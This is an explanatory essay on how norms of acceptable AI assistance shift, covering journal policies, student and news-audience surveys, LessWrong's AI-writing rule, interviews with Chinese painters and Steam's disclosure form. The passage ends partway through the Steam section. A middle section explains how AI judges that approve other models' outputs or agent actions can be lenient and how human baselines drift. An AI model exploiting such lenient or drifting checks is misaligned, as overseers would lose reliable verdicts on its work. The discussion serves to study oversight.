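# How norms of acceptable AI assistance drift and what that means for oversight

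## What a norm of acceptable AI assistance is, and what counts as drift

A norm of acceptable AI assistance is a shared understanding of how much a generative AI system may contribute to work that a person presents or answers for. People began to need such norms much more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and journals, art markets and software projects have since settled on quite different ones. Related norms for checking AI systems themselves set how good or safe an AI's output must look before a person or another AI system approves it.

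Suppose a biologist writes a clumsy paragraph, asks a chatbot to make the English clearer, and puts the result in a manuscript she submits to *Science* in February 2023. A few weeks earlier, H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, had announced in *Science* that authors could not use text generated by ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and that doing so would be scientific misconduct on a par with plagiarism. *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen, called this far more black and white than other publishers' approach. Thorp's wording made no exception for editing, so a strict editor could have treated the biologist's reworded paragraph as generated text.

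Now suppose she submits the same paragraph in 2026. Thorp's January 2026 editorial, quoted in *Resisting A.I. Slop* (Simanaitis, 2026), a post on a personal blog, allows authors to use a language model to edit for clarity and readability without disclosing it. Three years earlier, the same paragraph might have led to a misconduct charge.

Since the paragraph is the same, the new verdict has to come from a change in the tool, the rule or the reader. The rule certainly changed. The main step came in November 2023, when the publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), dropped what it called its "very restrictive stance" and let authors use AI as a writing aid if they acknowledged it, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). According to AAAS slides, authors also had to declare the tool's version and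 the prompt. Authors no longer have to declare AI use for language editing, but they must still declare it for drafting and translation, according to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks.

Whether the reader changed is harder to say. An editor who had hardly ever knowingly read AI-edited prose in early 2023 has by now read a great deal of it, and may have stopped minding it or may mind it more. An archive of policies would not show either change. Better chatbots have an indirect effect, since they can change what an editor infers about the author's own effort from a paragraph that already exists.

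*The New Atlantis*, a journal of science and technology, might have moved the other way. It now bans AI-edited text, even if the AI only fixed the grammar, according to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026). Its editors presume that prose that reads like AI came from an AI unless the writer proves otherwise. Unsolicited submissions rose from fewer than ten per month before ChatGPT to 83 in July 2026. The biologist's paragraph would face stricter rules there today than at many journals in 2023.

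### From spell-checking to full generation

AI assistance means any contribution by a generative AI system to work that a person presents or is responsible for, from a moved comma to a whole essay, picture or program. For academic manuscripts alone, the STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) distinguishes nine activities: correcting language, translating, drafting text, making illustrations, plotting results, tidying data, tidying code, finding references, and presenting AI-generated content as real research data. The association, a trade body for publishers, advised in 2023 that authors need not disclose language correction and that publishers should prohibit faking data, and most of the dispute is about the activities in between.

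The boundaries are vague, and the biologist's paragraph is a borderline case. Under the STM scheme, a tool that refines text "written primarily by humans" counts as language correction, while a tool that significantly expands or rewrites text counts as drafting. The scheme does not define how much rewriting is significant. Its compilers also declined to define AI, because opinions vary about whether it includes tools such as traditional spell-checkers. The definition of AI assistance used here excludes a spell-checker that looks words up in a list, since it generates nothing, but includes a language model that makes the same correction. A software update can replace the first with the second behind the same button in a word processor. A rule that allows "grammar checkers" would then permit more than it did when it was written, even though its wording had not changed.

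### What others do and what others think one ought to do

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) argues that a social norm has three parts, which distinguish it from what most people do and from what most people approve of. The first is an empirical expectation, the belief that enough of the relevant group conforms. The second is a normative expectation, the belief that enough of the group thinks one ought to conform, and may punish those who do not. The third is a conditional preference, meaning that a person prefers to conform provided that she holds both beliefs. Without the normative expectation, the result is a convention, like a customary way of greeting strangers, which people follow because others do and which needs no policing.

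In this account, a researcher follows the norm of declaring AI drafting if she thinks that her colleagues declare it and would think badly of her if she didn't. If she comes to believe that hardly anyone declares it, her reason to do so weakens, even if her own views on honesty haven't changed. How many people count as "enough" varies from person to person, and people have to guess how many others comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), discussing the same theory, imagines a large group of thieves moving into a scrupulously honest town. Over time the townspeople stop expecting honesty from each other, and the norm probably disappears without anyone having argued against it.

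Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and they can be wrong. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members dislike a norm, each supposes that the others support it, and all keep conforming, a condition known as pluralistic ignorance. For example, every member of a department might privately think AI editing is harmless but hide it from the rest. A survey of what members themselves find acceptable would make the department look permissive. For Bicchieri's purposes, it would be better to ask members what their colleagues find acceptable, because she predicts that where the two answers differ, the second will guide behaviour.

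Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses alongside Bicchieri's, hold instead that a norm exists only where a significant share of the group has the supporting attitude and a significant share knows that it does. On their view, the secretive department has no norm against AI editing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines norms by patterns of sanctioning, so behaviour is normative when people conventionally encourage it or discourage its opposite, whether or not it is common. Researchers would need different data for each account. Bicchieri's has the practical advantage that it separates behaviour, private opinion and perceived opinion, so researchers can detect when they change at different speeds.

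### Stated rule, practice and enforcement

Institutions add written policies to these expectations. The stated rule is what people or institutions say is acceptable, practice is what people do, and enforcement is what somebody penalises. The three can differ widely. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals and estimated the share of AI-written text in 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, nearly always one requiring disclosure. AI-written text grew just as fast in those journals as in the ones with no policy. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, 76 disclosed using AI for writing.

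That last figure probably overstates nondisclosure, since He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments sections, and a few journals collect declarations in a cover letter or submission form instead. They also lacked the dates on which journals adopted their policies, so some rules may have been too new to have any effect. Still, they put the ratio of apparent use to disclosure at about 40 to 1 for the first quarter of 2025, and declarations made outside the paper would have to be very common to close a gap that large.

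Enforcement is the least visible of the three. In *From policing authors to stewarding science*, Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026) find critical gaps in enforcement, even though most scientific journals now have AI policies. Nair, writing for a company that serves authors, reports that in August 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction. This is still only a stated rule until an editor retracts a paper under it. According to Manusights, editors at *Science* may decline a manuscript over inappropriate use of AI, but the published policies describe no dedicated step for detecting it.

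A rise in use does not by itself show that a norm has moved. Among the journals in He and Bu's sample that require disclosure, 96.8% allow AI for writing and editing, so much of the new use broke no stated rule, and their method could not separate polishing from wholesale generation. People may also use a tool more because it has become cheaper or better, without changing their minds about where its use should stop. Or more people may break a norm and feel guilty about it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of simulated societies of AI agents, addresses this problem by privately asking each agent, every round, what it expects others to do and what it expects others to approve. Studies of people also need to measure both expectations.

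*Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-mediated communication, suggests that a habit has become an expectation when its absence is noticeable and calls for justification. This sign is more telling than frequency, because a count of AI users would not show whether authors had started to apologise for prose that no AI has polished. The paper offers this as a condition to look for and does not claim that any field has met it.

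### Drift and revision, in either direction

A norm is revised when people openly change what counts as acceptable and state their reasons. It drifts when what counts as acceptable changes without anyone deciding on the change or giving reasons for it. Either kind of change can make the norm looser or stricter. The best-known story about AI norms is that they gradually loosen, so changes that make them stricter also deserve some attention.

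*多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* (钟, 2026) reports that in October 2026 several Chinese journals stopped accepting manuscripts that AI had even polished. Other journals had earlier allowed AI for polishing. Editors at a journal of Wutai Mountain studies gave invented references and made-up historical facts in submissions as their reason. Editors at a youth studies journal argued that an idea cannot be separated from its wording, so a polished text no longer fully reflects the author's thinking. They also conceded that they could not reliably detect AI's part in submissions or in articles they had already published. The journals changed their stated rule openly and for reasons that others can dispute, but enforcement may hardly have changed.

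The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* went further and announced in advance that its policy will change as opinion in the discipline settles. The policy deliberately errs on the restrictive side, and BJPS (2026) introduces it by saying that neither academia nor philosophy has reached a consensus. PLOS Medicine (2026) explained its own updated rules in a December editorial.

Drift leaves no such documents. Referees might gradually stop querying AI-edited prose, for example, or an editor might become stricter and start rejecting fluent manuscripts from unknown authors on a hunch. Growing used to something or copying colleagues may be enough to cause drift. Showing that it has happened usually requires having the same items judged again under the same conditions. Drift can lead to a better standard, and a committee can give bad reasons for adopting a worse one. The problem with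 drift is that nobody has examined the new standard, so nobody can say whether it is better or worse.

Real cases mix drift and deliberate revision. In its *Generative AI policies for journals*, the publisher Elsevier commits to updating its rules as "practices, technologies and standards evolve". If a habit spreads among authors without anyone deciding on it, and a publisher then writes it into its policy with a justification, the policy change is a revision, but the content of the new rule came from drift. A policy can also change without the norm changing. A journal can rewrite its policy in an afternoon and authors may carry on as before, since there is no comparably simple way to change a social norm on purpose, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Ryan Muldoon.

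### Verdicts on AI, and verdicts by AI

So far people have been judging people's work. An oversight judgment is a verdict on whether an AI system's output or action is good, correct, safe or permitted. It may come from a person or, increasingly, from an AI judge, which is an AI model that gives these verdicts as scores, labels, preferences or approvals.

An AI judge is usually a language model with a particular set of instructions. It takes an item to judge, the request the item was meant to satisfy, and some criteria, and returns a short verdict, such as 7 out of 10, "relevant", "answer B is better", or "allow". In search, where the practice is well established, the model takes a query and a document and labels how relevant the document is. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in this way for its search engine, Bing. AI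 judges are attractive because they return labels almost at once, while trained human assessors need time and coordination.

Developers add up the verdicts to rank competing models or search systems. They also use them as training data, so that a new model learns to produce what the judge preferred, and to approve actions. For example, when a coding agent proposes to delete a folder, a second model may decide whether the command can run without human review. A lenient judge can make a ranking misleading, pass its preferences on to a new model, or allow a deletion that should have been blocked.

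The usual way to tell whether an AI judge is lenient is to compare it with a human baseline, a term with two meanings that are easily confused. In one, researchers collect verdicts from people, treat them as correct, and score the AI judge by how closely it agrees with them. Dietz and colleagues give an example. They took search systems from a 2024 competition and re-sorted their results with an AI judge called Umbrela. When Umbrela also did the marking, twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 out of 1. With human labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Re-sorting had also improved results by human standards, but the human labels were needed to find out how much Umbrela's scores were inflated.

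In the other meaning, human performance is the score to compare against. Suppose someone plants 100 known faults in a set of programs, and experienced reviewers find 60 of them while an AI judge finds 70. The planted faults determine what is correct, so the AI judge can do better than people. It could not if human labels determined what is correct, because every disagreement with them would count as its error, even when it was right and the people were wrong.

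Both baselines depend on people, whose standards can change. If labellers come to see things as the AI judge does, the published agreement figure rises even though the judge is no better. If reviewers lose practice because an AI usually does the checking, they may find only 50 faults next year, and the same judge's published lead over them will grow. This case is like that of the biologist's paragraph, with an AI's output in place of her prose and an overseer in place of the editor. When people pass something they would once have stopped, or stop something they would once have passed, did anyone decide on the change, and if not, did the AI's own verdicts cause it?

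## Writing: what people accept, do and permit

Surveys of undergraduates at British universities provide some of the best evidence on whether people now accept writing they would once have rejected. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, has asked undergraduates three times which uses of generative AI in assessed work they have tried and which they would typically consider acceptable. Kortext, which sells AI study tools to universities, sponsored all three surveys. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) sets the answers side by side, and on the whole opinion and practice did not move together.

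### British undergraduates

Practice changed first and most. The share of students who had used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in the 2024 survey to 88% a year later. Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, called behaviour change on that scale within 12 months almost unheard of. By the 2026 survey, the share had reached 94%. The table gives the shares for four specific uses.

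| Use of AI in assessed work | Acceptable, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Have done it, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 66% | 63% | 58% | 36% | 58% | 61% |
| Generating text, then editing it oneself | 17% | 25% | 23% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 7% | 21% | 22% | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| Including AI-generated text unedited | 3% | 6% | 15% | 3% | 8% | 12% |

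Between 2024 and 2026, students became more willing to accept all three ways of putting AI-generated text into an assignment, and acceptance of unedited text rose fivefold. Over the same period, they became less willing to accept AI as a study aid, including for explaining concepts, suggesting research ideas and structuring their thoughts. Just over half of students accepted each of the last two uses in 2024. By 2026, 46% accepted using AI to suggest research ideas and 43% accepted using it to structure their thoughts.

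Between 2024 and 2026, students came to distinguish less sharply between kinds of AI help, rather than becoming more accepting of all of them. The gap between the most and least accepted uses fell from 63 percentage points to 43. Most students still reject unedited AI text, which 85% did not tick as acceptable in 2026. Perhaps more surprisingly, 42% did not tick having a concept explained, although this is among the most innocent uses of AI and 61% of students had done it.

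Careless answering may account for some of the change, but it is probably not the main explanation. If more respondents ticked boxes at random, the popular answers would fall and the rare ones would rise, without anyone changing their mind. But the same should have happened to the answers about practice, and it didn't. Between 2025 and 2026 the share who had used AI to explain concepts rose three points, and the share who had used it to summarise an article rose two.

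The lists of answers also grew. HEPI added summarising an article in 2025, then searching the internet and making visual aids in 2026, so Stephenson and Armstrong warn readers to compare the years with caution. A longer list might draw ticks away from familiar answers such as explaining concepts, but it is unlikely to more than double the ticks for unedited text. The method also changed after the first survey, which UCAS, the university admissions service, ran. The pollster Savanta ran the later ones, questioning 1,041 students in December 2024 and 1,054 in December 2025, with a margin of error of about three points each time. The rise from 6% to 15% for unedited text is far too large to be sampling noise, while the fall from 63% to 58% for explaining concepts is only just too large.

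#### Why the gap closed

In 2024 acceptance was on average 16 points higher than use. The gap shrank to six points in 2025 and four in 2026, and in two cases use now exceeds acceptance, though by no more than the margin of error. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that this reflects the normal lag in adopting a new technology, because students had opinions about these tools before they had tried them and their use caught up later.

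The published figures support that reading fairly well. Across the six uses that appear in all three surveys, average acceptance was 33% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and about 35% in 2026, while average use rose from 18% to 31% and then 32%. The gap narrowed almost entirely because students did more of what they or other students already considered fine. Someone who saw only the use figures might wrongly conclude that standards had collapsed between 2024 and 2025.

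That average conceals the change at the bottom of the table, where the lag explanation works less well. In 2024, equal numbers of students accepted and used unedited AI text. Use was slightly ahead in 2025 (8% against 6%), and acceptance was ahead in 2026 (15% against 12%). These differences are too small to establish that students started pasting in AI text and then came to approve of it. The totals also don't show whether the 12% who had done it are mostly the same people as the 15% who approve, since students can paste in AI text and still think it is wrong.

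The surveys also don't follow the same students from year to year, so if newer students arrive with different standards, the average can change without any individual changing their mind. Students who answered in 2024 have been graduating, and those replacing them encountered chatbots earlier in their education. Freeman reports that 45% of students in the 2025 survey had used AI at school.

Universities were also changing their rules during this period. The share of students who agreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI rose from 29% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, and 65% said in 2026 that assessment had changed significantly because of AI. Some courses now require students to use it. A student who ticks "acceptable" may therefore be reporting a local rule. If so, part of the change in opinion comes from universities openly revising their rules. HEPI's question doesn't separate the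 rule from the student's own view. It also leaves out what students think other students approve of, which on Bicchieri's account is the belief that would hold the norm in place. HEPI's closest question is about motives, and 14% of students in 2026 gave other students' use of AI as a reason for their own. People are not very good at noticing when they copy others, so the true share could be much higher.

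The surveys show enforcement only indirectly, through students' fears of being caught. In 2025, 53% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating put them off using AI, and 76% thought their institution would spot AI in assessed work. In 2026, fear of accusation was still among the most common deterrents, but significantly fewer students mentioned it. Perhaps universities were penalising less, or perhaps students had learned which uses were safe. An opinion survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but misconduct records would help.

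### American writers and news audiences

Outside universities, more repeated surveys have measured what people do than what they accept. *Writing and AI* (2025), a YouGov poll of 1,147 American adult citizens in August 2025, found that 60% never used AI tools to help them write and 12% used them at least weekly. YouGov asked again a year later, and *Who uses AI to write?* reported that 51% never used them and 17% used them at least weekly. This is a much slower change than among British students.

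Most of those who did use it in 2025 used it for modest tasks. About half had used it to generate ideas or reword particular sentences, 18% had sent whole documents that the AI wrote and they edited, and 8% had sent whole AI-written documents unedited. YouGov found that 35% of frequent users had AI write entire documents for them to edit and send, compared with 10% of occasional users. We can't tell from a single poll whether people delegate more as they get used to the tool or whether people who like delegating use it more often.

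Among YouGov's published questions, the closest to acceptability is about willingness to use AI. According to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), in April 2026 39% of Americans had not used AI to draft or proofread written content and would not consider doing so, while 32% had not but would consider it. For writing an email to someone, 52% would not consider it. The higher figure for email is odd, given how routine most email is. People may imagine a message to a friend, who would expect the sender's own words, or they may find emails too short to be worth the trouble. Refusing to use a tool is only weak evidence of disapproval, since people can avoid a tool without objecting to it.

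For change over time in what people want from other people's writing, the best series is on journalism. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford had YouGov put the same questions to about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in 2024 and again in 2025. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, report the share who were comfortable using news produced in each of four ways:

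| How the news is produced | Comfortable, 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% | −2 points |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 0 |
| Mostly by a human journalist, with some help from AI | 43% | +2 points |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% | +4 points |

The researchers do not treat differences of two points or less as meaningful. By that standard, comfort with AI in news showed no meaningful change, and the only shift was towards news without AI.

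Over the same year, the share of respondents who used a generative AI system in a given week rose from 18% to 34%. The proportion who thought journalists always or often used AI rose by at least three points for every task the survey repeated, and from 43% to 51% for editing spelling and grammar. Comfort with AI doing that editing was 53% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, and comfort with AI writing the text of an article went from 31% to 33%. So people used AI more and thought newsrooms did too, but their standard for newsrooms stayed about the same. This is some evidence against the view that exposure alone loosens norms, though one year may be too short to show an effect, and comfort with using AI for headlines rose slightly, from 38% to 41%.

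Comfort with fully automated news had not risen by 2026 either. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, adding Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12% of respondents across the nine were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The 2025 figure was also 12%, but the two are not strictly comparable because the new countries could have moved the average either way. In 2026, 38% of respondents used generative AI to get information each week, compared with 24% in the six countries in 2025, but comfort with news made entirely by AI showed no similar increase.

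Comfort differs somewhat from acceptance, since someone might consider a machine-written football report legitimate and still not want to read it. News audiences also judge other people's use of AI, while HEPI's students judge their own, and most people find it easier to keep to a strict standard when it doesn't restrict what they do themselves. Only 33% of the 2025 respondents thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, so news audiences have a practical reason for wariness that a student checking her own essay lacks.

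### Disclosure as a rule for other people

People's standards for themselves and for others differ especially widely on disclosure. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, TechRadar, August 2026) reports that about half of adults would publish such work without disclosing the AI's role, even though they believe other people should disclose it. TechRadar's tags for the article include Use.AI, which may be the survey's sponsor.

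Some of the people who wouldn't disclose in a result like this may still be consistent. Suppose that 50% of adults would keep quiet and 80% think others should disclose. At least 30% of adults must then be in both groups, but the other 20% who would keep quiet could consistently think that disclosure doesn't matter. The wording also affects the answer a great deal. One respondent might read "mainly" and picture a press release, while another pictures a novel. People also often don't do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case.

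Even so, the finding fits the wide gap that He and Bu found between journal authors' apparent use of AI and their disclosures. On a cynical reading, authors support the norm as long as it binds somebody else. Bicchieri's theory offers a kinder reading, in which a person may sincerely think everybody ought to disclose but keep quiet because they expect to be penalized if they alone are honest. If the kinder reading is right, people who see many others disclose should start disclosing too, whereas the cynical reading predicts that they still won't.

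People currently see few disclosures. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that, on average across nine countries, 24% of respondents had seen a label in the past week saying that something was made with AI. A survey could test the two readings directly by asking people whether they would disclose if most of their colleagues did.

### LessWrong's two policies

Surveys rarely show how a rule works in practice. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, is a useful example because its moderators publicly explained why they replaced their first policy and then argued with users about the new one.

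LessWrong's first policy on AI writing, in place by March 2025, let established users write with AI's help if they added significant value beyond what the AI produced, vouched for everything in the result, and left out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. They also had to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use AI text at all. Authors could share raw AI output in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

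As written, this was a fairly permissive rule about effort and responsibility, but its clause about style mattered most in practice. When LessWrong announced the replacement in 2026, the moderators described the old policy as a de facto ban on AI writing, which they had enforced "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". They attributed the inconsistency to somewhat accidental choices in how they had set up their moderation system.

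That admission is rare direct evidence of drift in enforcement. The moderators reviewed only new users' posts before they went onto the site, so established, well-known users could break the rule even though the moderators had not decided to let them and had no reason to. An outsider comparing the published policy in early 2025 with the same page a year later would have found nothing to explain why two similar posts were treated differently.

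#### What the new rule counts as AI writing

The 2026 policy defines "LLM (large language model) output" to include text that a model wrote, text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, and text that a model wrote and a person revised. The moderators decide whether an edit was substantial, and a footnote gives their standard as "We'll know it when we see it." LLM output must go into a visibly marked block that names the model. The policy exempts code, light editing by a model, and facts, arguments or examples that an author found with a model's help but put in their own words.

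An author may now put any amount of AI text in the body of a post if it is labelled, though the moderators warn that readers may not like it and that new users whose posts consist mostly of labelled AI text will probably not get approval. For unlabelled text, however, the rule became stricter. Under the 2025 wording, an established user could have a model write a first draft, rework it thoroughly and post it as her own. Under the 2026 wording, that text counts as LLM output, however thoroughly she reworked it.

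Enforcement tightened more clearly. The moderators said they would run established users' posts through the same automated detector as newcomers' posts, reject those that scored above a threshold, and lower the threshold for everyone. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also more human writing that resembles it.

#### The argument from testimony

The moderators' main reason comes from the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. It argues that readers care about the thinking behind words at least as much as the words, that text from present-day models has no such thinking behind it, and that people therefore shouldn't share it as though someone had written it. When a person writes that a result surprised her, for example, readers learn something about both the result and her. They can ask what she had expected, and she can answer. If a model wrote that sentence under her name,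 it may report surprise that nobody felt.

For the moderators' purposes, it is enough that the named author didn't produce the text, and they avoid the hard question of whether models have anything like thoughts. In their example, an author is asked why she is so confident of a claim, rereads the sentence, and has to admit that she didn't write it and isn't confident. They think AI editing causes the same problem less obviously, since a model asked to polish a paragraph will add qualifiers and swap words in ways that change its meaning, and authors tend to miss the changes.

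The weaker premise makes the argument easier to defend but also makes it cover much more. Ghostwriters and heavy-handed human editors also put their own wording under an author's name, and the policy doesn't require anyone to label that. When one commenter objected that purely human writing fails the same test, the reply was that it does, but that the problem is much worse with language models. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how often authors miss changes in meaning. That rate could be measured, and it could differ between careful and careless users or change as models improve. The argument also has less force for text such as installation instructions, where it hardly matters who chose the wording, than for a statement that an experiment was surprising, where it matters a lot who was surprised.

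One of the moderators partly disagreed with the others and was more worried about AI text. This moderator thinks that posting a sentence implies a promise that it is interesting and worth the reader's time, whoever's opinion it expresses, so an author who posts a dull AI essay lets readers down even if they sincerely agree with every word.

#### The case of Neel Nanda

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, objected that the new rule, as he read it, would have required him to mark several of his popular posts as AI output. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose modeled on samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. He said that in practice he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested letting authors declare instead that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written every word.

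A moderator rejected the declaration, saying that people can't be trusted to judge this about themselves and that even high-reputation users were getting it wrong too often. But the moderators told Nanda that his posts were fine. They hadn't noticed anything wrong with them, and the automated detector had scored all four 0.0. One moderator added that cleaning up a dictated transcript was different from AI writing and that the policy's drafters hadn't considered it.

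This outcome is sensible, but the policy now fits its purpose poorly. The rule is meant to let readers rely on a post as the author's testimony, whereas the detector measures whether the prose resembles a model's. A stiffly worded post could be rejected even if its author believes every word, and an author who has trained a model to copy her voice could publish opinions she has never held. In effect, the policy still depends heavily on the style clause that caused the trouble in 2025, which is now applied with software. The moderators offer a partial remedy by letting authors write to them before publishing to ask for permission to leave out the label.

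Detection may also get harder. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, someone evidently involved in screening submissions wrote that AI text had become much harder to recognise within a month or two, and expected that screeners would soon be unable to spot it. A year later, the moderators were relying on detection more heavily. If models keep getting better at imitating human writing, the same threshold will let more AI text through each year, and enforcement will loosen again without any change to the rule.

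### Two rules that met in the middle

*Science* began with a ban in 2023 and loosened it in stages, while LessWrong at first allowed reworked AI drafts without a label and later required one. Their rules are now much the same. Authors may have a model lightly edit their text without disclosing it, but they must tell readers or editors if the model drafted the text.

Some of the resemblance is superficial. A declaration to *Science* covers a whole manuscript, while a LessWrong block marks the specific passage. LessWrong also screens posts automatically, a step that *Science*'s published policies don't mention. A researcher who submitted an undeclared AI draft would probably be more likely to have it rejected by LessWrong than by *Science*, though *Science* could do far more damage to her career.

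*Science* and LessWrong both changed their rules openly and gave reasons, so the changes count as revisions. LessWrong tightened both its stated rule for unlabelled text and its enforcement, after a period in which enforcement against established users had drifted away from the policy. *Science* loosened its stated rule, but there is no comparable record of what its editors penalised. Among British students, practice loosened a great deal. Their average opinion hardly moved, but they became more accepting of unedited AI text and less accepting of AI study help. American adults wrote with AI more often, but there is no repeated measure of what they found acceptable. News audiences used AI far more but held journalists to roughly the same standard, and if anything they came to like news made without AI more.

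## Images: where artists, game stores and photo editors draw the line

In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed the same group of Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, whereas HEPI questioned different students each year. Digital painters make illustrations, concept designs and game or animation art in programs such as Photoshop. Few people had used an image generator when the interviews began, but by the end some clients were treating AI sketches as standard.

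### Seventeen painters over five years

The researchers recruited 17 painters, 11 professionals and six hobbyists, through posts on Chinese social media. Two interviewers talked to each painter for 60 to 90 minutes a year, using the same guide every year. They asked about the painter's background, experience with generative AI, attitudes to it and expectations. Fourteen painters took part in the final year, and 13 took part in all five years.

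In 2021 most of the painters were curious about AI image tools, and one compared them to a toy. A year later AI pictures were all over the art forums, and many of the painters called them garbage or soulless. Some of their objections had little to do with quality. One professional said that she bases a drawing of a forest on a place she has been, whereas an AI works out what a forest statistically looks like. A hobbyist asked what her signature would mean if people couldn't tell her work from a machine's.

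Between 2022 and 2024 several painters began to use AI for parts of the job, such as references, colour schemes, backgrounds and rough sketches to show clients. They still chose, corrected and finished the pictures themselves. Some changed their practice much more than their opinions, which a survey of AI use would not show. One painter said in 2024 that AI could finish in a minute what took him ten days, adding, "I still stubbornly believe my work looks better, but that doesn't matter".

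By 2025 some painters kept parts of a picture for themselves. The hobbyist who had worried about her signature now sketches by hand and lets AI lay down the base colours, where she always used to get stuck. She then corrects what looks wrong and adds the details herself. A professional lets AI do backgrounds and sometimes rough layouts but never a character's face, because she would then feel she was "just approving someone else's work instead of drawing". Meng and colleagues don't say how many painters had a rule like this. Two of the 14 interviewed that year said they would limit AI to early ideas.

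#### The limits that lasted

Meng and colleagues conclude that authorship, copyright and labour continued to limit what the painters would delegate, even as their practical and aesthetic judgments changed. The evidence is strongest for authorship. Painters who used AI for backgrounds or colours still wanted to call the picture theirs, and they arranged their work so that they could do so truthfully.

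Concerns about copyright seem to persist without preventing artists from using AI. In 2022 one illustrator said that an AI that borrowed from her drawings without asking was stealing her future opportunities. By 2024 she found it extremely convenient to generate backgrounds with AI, though she may still have objected to how companies train these systems.

The painters became more concerned about labour as they gained experience. The same illustrator used to make one concept drawing a week, which her company considered fast. By 2025 she could make three or four a day for about the same money, and clients asked for more revisions because she was quick. Five of the 14 painters interviewed that year reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment.

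#### Painters who took another path

Not everyone moved from resisting AI, to delegating to it, to deliberately dividing the work with it. A design student who had called AI pictures "visual gibberish" in 2022 was no longer angry by 2025, but he couldn't name a skill he could still contribute. A game artist said in 2022 that AI couldn't achieve the composition and mood his studio depended on. By 2025 he had left the company, and he said people he knew who were still in the industry were getting offers of half his old salary. Other painters kept refusing to use AI or grew tired of it. Six of the 14 found AI's polish monotonous.

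#### Colleagues and clients

Colleagues seem to have influenced practice early. In 2022 the painter who later conceded that his own preference didn't matter said he already felt out of touch if he ignored the AI drafts in his work chat. Another painter said in 2023 that people in her group had laughed at AI drawings a year before and now posted them casually. In Bicchieri's terms, what people expected others to do had changed. Clients then brought in views about what painters ought to do. In 2024 a client casually asked a painter whether her team used AI for concept sketches, while the team was still arguing about it.

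But the painters didn't settle on one norm. Four of the 14 said in 2025 that their communities had split into people who rejected AI and people who embraced it. One muted three or four group chats because she was sick of both sides.

The professionals seem to have delegated earlier and more often than the hobbyists, which deadlines and clients might explain. Meng and colleagues name five professionals who did so, but according to their own table, one of the five started the study as a hobbyist and turned professional later. The groups are so small that reclassifying one person could affect the comparison.

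#### What repeated interviews can show

The same people answered the same questions, so the changes can't come from new people with different standards joining the group, as they might among British students. The interviewers also recorded each opinion at the time, so the findings don't depend on memory. If the game artist now recalled always having worried about AI, his 2022 transcript would show that he hadn't.

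The questions stayed the same, but the meaning of "generative AI" changed. In 2021 it meant avatar makers, style-transfer apps and Photoshop's Neural Filters, and by 2025 it meant systems that could produce a finished picture from a sentence. A painter who despised the pictures in 2022 and admired some in 2023 may have applied the same standard to better pictures. To tell whether the painters' standards had changed or the pictures had improved, the researchers would have had to show them the same images each year.

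A sample of seventeen volunteers from one trade also can't show what share of painters changed in each way, or whether illustrators in other countries did the same. The four who missed some or all of the later interviews might have given different accounts. Being asked about AI every year may have made the painters think harder about their limits, which could have produced some of the careful rules they described in 2025.

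### Steam's disclosure form

Valve runs Steam, the leading store for PC games, and needs one rule for thousands of studios. In June 2023 it said it would not allow games with AI-generated content until it had learned more, according to Sports Illustrated's *Steam will allow games with AI content*. *Valve announces AI policy*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, dates the policy that replaced this one to 10 January 2024. Valve would now release the vast majority of games that used AI, but developers had to describe that use in a form before release, and Valve would show much of that description to shoppers.

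Under the original wording of Valve's *Content Survey*, the documentation for that form, developers had to disclose "any kind of content (art/code/sound/etc)" made with the help of AI tools. If a game generated content while people played it, they also had to describe the safeguards against illegal material.

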